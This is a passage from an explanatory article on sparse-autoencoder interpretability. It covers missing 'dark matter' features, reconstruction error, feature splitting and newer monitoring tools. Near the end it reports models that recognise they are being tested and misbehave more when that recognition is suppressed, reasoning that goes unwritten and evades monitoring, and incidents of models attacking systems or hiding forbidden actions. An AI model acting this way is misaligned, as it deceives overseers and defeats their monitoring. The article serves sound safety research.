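| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 | Wu and colleagues |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 | Wu and colleagues |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.191 | 0.140 | Wu and colleagues |
| Sparse autoencoder, rerun without filter | 0.293 | 0.387 | Arad and colleagues |
| Sparse autoencoder, strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 | Arad and colleagues |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but part of it did not come from the filter. Their rerun without a filter already scored much higher than the original, perhaps because they sampled different instructions or the model that rates the answers is inconsistent. At layer 31, the filter raised the score only from 0.387 to 0.470. The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose feature failed the test, while the scores for prompting and the other methods cover all 500. Even so, the filtered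 features scored only about half as high as prompting.

Later work confirms that the choice of feature matters, but not that the output score is the best way to choose. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's next-token predictions, which raised the average steering score on Gemma 2 2B from 0.133 to 0.328. Before selection, features that were easier to interpret were only slightly better for steering. Among the selected features, the study found essentially no relationship between interpretability and steering performance.

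*From Input to Output* (2026) compared filters at every level of strictness, so the result didn't depend on a single threshold. Its own filter uses an AI agent's descriptions of both what activates a feature and what the feature changes in the output. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, this filter did 30.5% better than the output-score filter and 23.2% better than no filter. The output-score filter therefore did about 6% worse than no filter there, so its success on the larger model may not carry over.

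Jørgensen and Hansen worked on the labels instead. They matched features in Gemma 2 9B to tags that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange give their posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. Steering with these features came close to AxBench's score for LoRA on several forums, but still scored below prompting. The labels were simpler than AxBench's, which helped prompting too. Results from the 50 best matches are also weak evidence of how well an average feature would steer.

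They regard steering as "controlled damage" to a model, which makes it less useful in a product than in research, where it can help test a feature's label. If turning up a supposed baseball feature makes the model write about baseball, the label probably describes more than a coincidence in the texts used to find it.

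## What the video calls dark matter

The title of the Welch Labs video comes from a short note by Chris Olah, "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?", in the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. Anthropic's researchers had recently extracted 13 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there, and Olah presumed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places. If each place has its own feature, the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the team had found.

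Olah compared the autoencoder to a telescope. Early autoencoders found only the most common features, like a telescope that picks up only the brightest stars, and better ones find rarer features. Some features may be so rare that no autoencoder will ever find them. Olah called these "dark matter", after the matter that astronomers can't observe directly but whose influence they can see. He wrote that they could be the vast majority of features, although each matters less because it seldom comes up. He also suggested that there might be "memorization features", perhaps very numerous and each active on very little text.

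The note is tentative. Its title has a question mark, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the whole issue like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The third-party notes on the Welch Labs video are more definite, defining dark matter as features that researchers haven't extracted "despite knowing they exist". Olah inferred their existence from the questions Claude could answer.

Later papers also use the term for an autoencoder's reconstruction error. According to the notes, the video uses Olah's meaning. The two meanings overlap, because a missing feature leaves an error whenever its concept comes up. But a feature active once in a billion tokens adds almost nothing to the average error, and an autoencoder can make large errors even when no feature is missing. In the worked example with three overlapping vectors, the autoencoder had all three directions and still left 25% of one activation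 unexplained.

### Evidence that features are missing

The best-known evidence is a test in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, or roughly 19 of 32, in the largest autoencoder.

To look for a concept, the researchers gave the model a prompt ending with the concept's name and took the five features most active on the last token. Claude described what each feature responded to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. This search could miss a feature that ranked below the top five or had a poor description, so the true share may be somewhat higher than 60%.

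They also checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Common concepts nearly always had a feature and rare ones usually didn't. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. That frequency is just under one in a million tokens for the smallest autoencoder and just under one in 12 million for the largest. By the same rule, a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens needs an autoencoder with about a billion live features.

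The compute needed to train an autoencoder is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the amount of training data. If the autoencoder has to see each concept a fixed number of times to learn it, the data must grow in proportion to the number of features, so a hundred times as many features would take about ten thousand times as much compute. Olah thought that features below some level of rarity might stay out of reach unless someone finds a method that is orders of magnitude more efficient.

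The rebuilt activation may still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. A coffee shop could also be represented by a combination of features, in which case Olah's count of missing features is too high. The borough test has the same weakness, because it shows which concepts have their own feature, not how much information the autoencoder loses.

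Autoencoders may also miss features for reasons other than rarity. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations in important ways, so the figure doesn't directly apply to Claude or Gemma.

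### The error that scale may not remove

Two months before the video, Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied the second kind of dark matter in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They examined 329 autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, mostly from Gemma Scope. They collected about 247,000 activations from 300 passages, fitted their predictions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

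Let e be the error, x − x̂. The researchers tried to predict it from the original activation in two ways (leaving out constant terms):

‖e‖² ≈ a · x

e ≈ Bx

The first uses a list of weights a to predict only the size of the error, while the second uses a table of weights B to predict the whole error vector. Both are linear, so they can only multiply the numbers in x by fixed weights and add the results.

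The predictions were surprisingly good. Engels and colleagues report predicting over 90% of the error's size and about half of the error vector, though the figures vary a lot between autoencoders, from 70% to 95% for the size and from 15% to 72% for the vector. Gemma Scope's rebuilt activations are still about 10% too short, but this shrinkage doesn't explain the result. If it did, the predicted error would point in the same direction as x, with a cosine similarity near 1, and the researchers measured about 0.5.

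A linear prediction works well for features that the autoencoder hasn't learned. Suppose the autoencoder has no feature for a unit vector u, which is at right angles to all the directions it does have. The error is then (x · u)u, which a fixed matrix of weights can compute exactly.

Other errors don't follow any linear rule. In the three-vector example, the autoencoder rebuilds 2d₁ and 2d₂ perfectly, so a linear rule that predicted no error for either would also predict no error for d₁ + d₂. But the autoencoder loses half of each vector in that sum.

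Engels and colleagues therefore split the error into a linear part, Bx, which looks like missing features, and a nonlinear remainder. As the autoencoders grew, with about the same number of features active per token, the linear part shrank, but in the middle layers of the Gemma models the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. This counts against the idea that scale alone will remove the error.

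The errors on individual tokens are consistent with this. The researchers predicted a larger autoencoder's error on each token by multiplying a smaller one's error on the same token by a single constant. The predictions got worse as the difference in size increased, but remained good. So the larger autoencoders mostly had high errors in the same contexts as the smaller ones, though the errors were somewhat lower.

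OpenAI's researchers had already found a similar limit when they fitted a curve to the average error of autoencoders with n features:

error(n) = c + k·n^(−p)

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but c remains. They speculated that c might come from parts of the activation that are denser than features, such as random noise.

Engels and colleagues then tried to reduce the nonlinear part by replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best feature strengths. The total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed, so a weak encoder is probably not the main cause of that part. When the researchers put rebuilt activations back into Gemma 2 9B, the linear and nonlinear parts each harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

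The evidence that the nonlinear part contains something other than features is weaker. New autoencoders trained on it left 59% of it unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and their features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small for two supposedly distinct kinds of error. In some other layers the nonlinear part did shrink as the autoencoders grew, and the forecast for much larger ones assumes that the trend in the middle layers continues. These results suggest, but don't prove, that making autoencoders larger won't be enough on its own.

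### Features that split or spread across layers

Missing features are the only open problem in the notes on the video, though Welch may have mentioned others. A month after the video, researchers from Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities published a much longer list, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025). It covers the field's methods, practical applications, and place in policy and society. Two problems with the methods make it harder to know what to count as a missing feature.

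The first is feature splitting. In the neighbourhood that Templeton and colleagues examined, the smallest Claude autoencoder had one San Francisco feature, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, which were more specific. Both larger autoencoders also had features for new concepts, including a group of earthquake features with no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

Training can favour splitting even when the model has no separate concept for the combination. Suppose a model represents San Francisco as (1, 0) and restaurants as (0, 1), so a text about restaurants in San Francisco produces (1, 1). An autoencoder with these two features rebuilds (1, 1) using each at a strength of 1. If it has room for a third feature along the diagonal, it can use that feature alone, at a strength of about 1.41.

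| Features used | Error | Sum of strengths | Number active |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, restaurants | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| San Francisco restaurants | 0 | 1.41 | 1 |

The third feature lowers both kinds of sparsity penalty and leaves the error at zero, so training pushes the autoencoder to learn it. A researcher might then conclude that the model has a separate concept for San Francisco restaurants, although it has only the two general ones. The San Francisco feature also does not activate on this text, so its label is now misleading. Researchers call this second effect feature absorption. Because of it, the list of features depends partly on the size of the autoencoder, and nobody knows which size is right or whether a right size exists.

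Anthropic's researchers saw signs of a related problem in real features. In work published in the same issue as Olah's note, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how relevant a concept was to each of 160,000 short passages, then checked whether the matching feature was active on the relevant ones. They found some evidence that several features together represent a broad topic, but weren't sure that this explained all the relevant passages where the feature was inactive.

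The second problem is that one feature may be spread across layers, which researchers call cross-layer superposition. Suppose two layers each add half of a feature, 0.5u, to the residual stream, and the autoencoder for each layer's update ignores anything weaker than 0.6. Neither autoencoder detects the feature, though the stream now contains it at full strength.

An autoencoder trained on the residual stream receives the sum of the earlier layers' outputs, which is one reason Anthropic's researchers used the stream for Claude 3 Sonnet. But they read it only halfway through the network, so they would see only part of a feature that later layers complete. The stream also doesn't show which layers produced the feature. Training a separate autoencoder for every layer, as Google DeepMind did for Gemma Scope, has a different problem, because the same concept can appear in many autoencoders' feature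 lists under unrelated numbers.

Engels and colleagues tried to explain some of the dark matter by using the features of earlier components to predict the error of an autoencoder at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. These features accounted for at most about 10% of the total error, which is useful for someone tracing a computation but leaves most of it unexplained.

### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

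Even with gaps, autoencoders could be worth using if their features helped with practical work. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested autoencoders on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The hard part was recognizing such intent in new jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

As a baseline, the researchers fitted a linear probe to the raw activations using labelled examples. The alternative used a few autoencoder features instead. The researchers expected this version to work better on new jailbreaks because, with only a few meaningful features, it should be less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training examples.

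The probe on sparse autoencoder features did worse than ordinary probes on the raw activations. The ordinary probes performed nearly perfectly, according to third-party notes on *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, the post that reported the result. Unlike a probe on a few features, a probe on the raw activation can use everything in it, including whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild. The team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because of this and other disappointing results.

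*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion. Autoencoders at first looked promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods did about as well. AxBench had already shown that prompting was far better than autoencoders for steering. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests rules out other uses.

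In December 2025 the DeepMind team explained a broader change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on a "proxy task", a concrete test on which performance should improve only if the research is helping.

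They regretted having judged autoencoders in 2024 mainly by how accurately they rebuilt activations at a given sparsity. Zero error would be wonderful but is unrealistic, and nobody could tell them what a researcher could do with an error that was smaller but still above zero. Engels worked on both the dark matter paper and this post, so the change came partly from someone who had studied the error.

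Their main example of the new approach came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, but it was also good at recognizing that it was being tested. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers found that the earlier score of zero was misleading without needing a full account of the network.

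One reader objected that nobody can predict the practical value of the most important scientific discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin would have done worse if they had considered only work likely to pay off within ten years. Another, a long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability, thought the outcome had been foreseeable. The DeepMind team said that ambitious work might succeed with more time and investment, and did not call for an end to it.

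Google DeepMind also continued to work on the tools, and in the same month it released Gemma Scope 2, a free collection of them for its Gemma 3 models.

### The case for continuing with autoencoders

A linear probe requires researchers to know what they are looking for and have labelled examples of it, whereas an autoencoder produces its list without being told which concepts to find. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this difference explains the conflicting results. Most of the failures come from tasks that use known concepts, such as detecting harmful prompts, while the successes come from discovering concepts nobody had thought to look for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also accepts that autoencoders are useful for discovery.

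This is a good reason to keep using them, for example when auditing a model whose faults are unknown. An unexpected feature can give an investigator a lead to check by other means. But the missing features limit what a search can rule out. If 40% of London boroughs have no feature of their own, failing to find a feature for some kind of deception is poor evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

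Anthropic has also continued to research autoencoders. Its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* included a fellowship project on turn-averaged sparse autoencoders.

### Turning activations into text

The interpretability team at Anthropic, where Olah wrote his note, has since changed its priorities too. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had long aimed to break models down into understandable components and describe how they work together. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce.

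Lindsey also gave reasons that have little to do with autoencoders. Developers often look for problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers also need to find out why a model acted as it did, after several incidents in which models attacked real systems or tried to hide forbidden actions.

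Some of the newer tools produce text instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the language model they want to study. The first, V, learns to turn an activation into a written description. The second, R, learns to turn that description back into an activation:

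text = V(x)

x̂ = R(text)

The researchers train both copies together to make x̂ as close to x as possible. The information has to pass through a piece of writing, rather than through a few active features as in a sparse autoencoder. Nobody has to label millions of features afterwards, and the text can describe how concepts relate.

Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so in its answer. AI agents with the tool also did better than those without it at investigating a model that researchers had trained to misbehave.

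The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code in which a phrase helps R rebuild the activation but means something else to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their main findings with other methods. The rebuilt activation still differs from the original, and readers can't tell from a fluent description what it leaves out.

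Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text to get one linear map for each layer. Some positions give very noisy results, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey sorted activations into groups and learned to discard the groups that produced poor read-outs (*Circuits Updates*, 2026). This version was more reliable at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

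Anthropic now monitors its deployed models with systems based on text-producing tools. Lindsey says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
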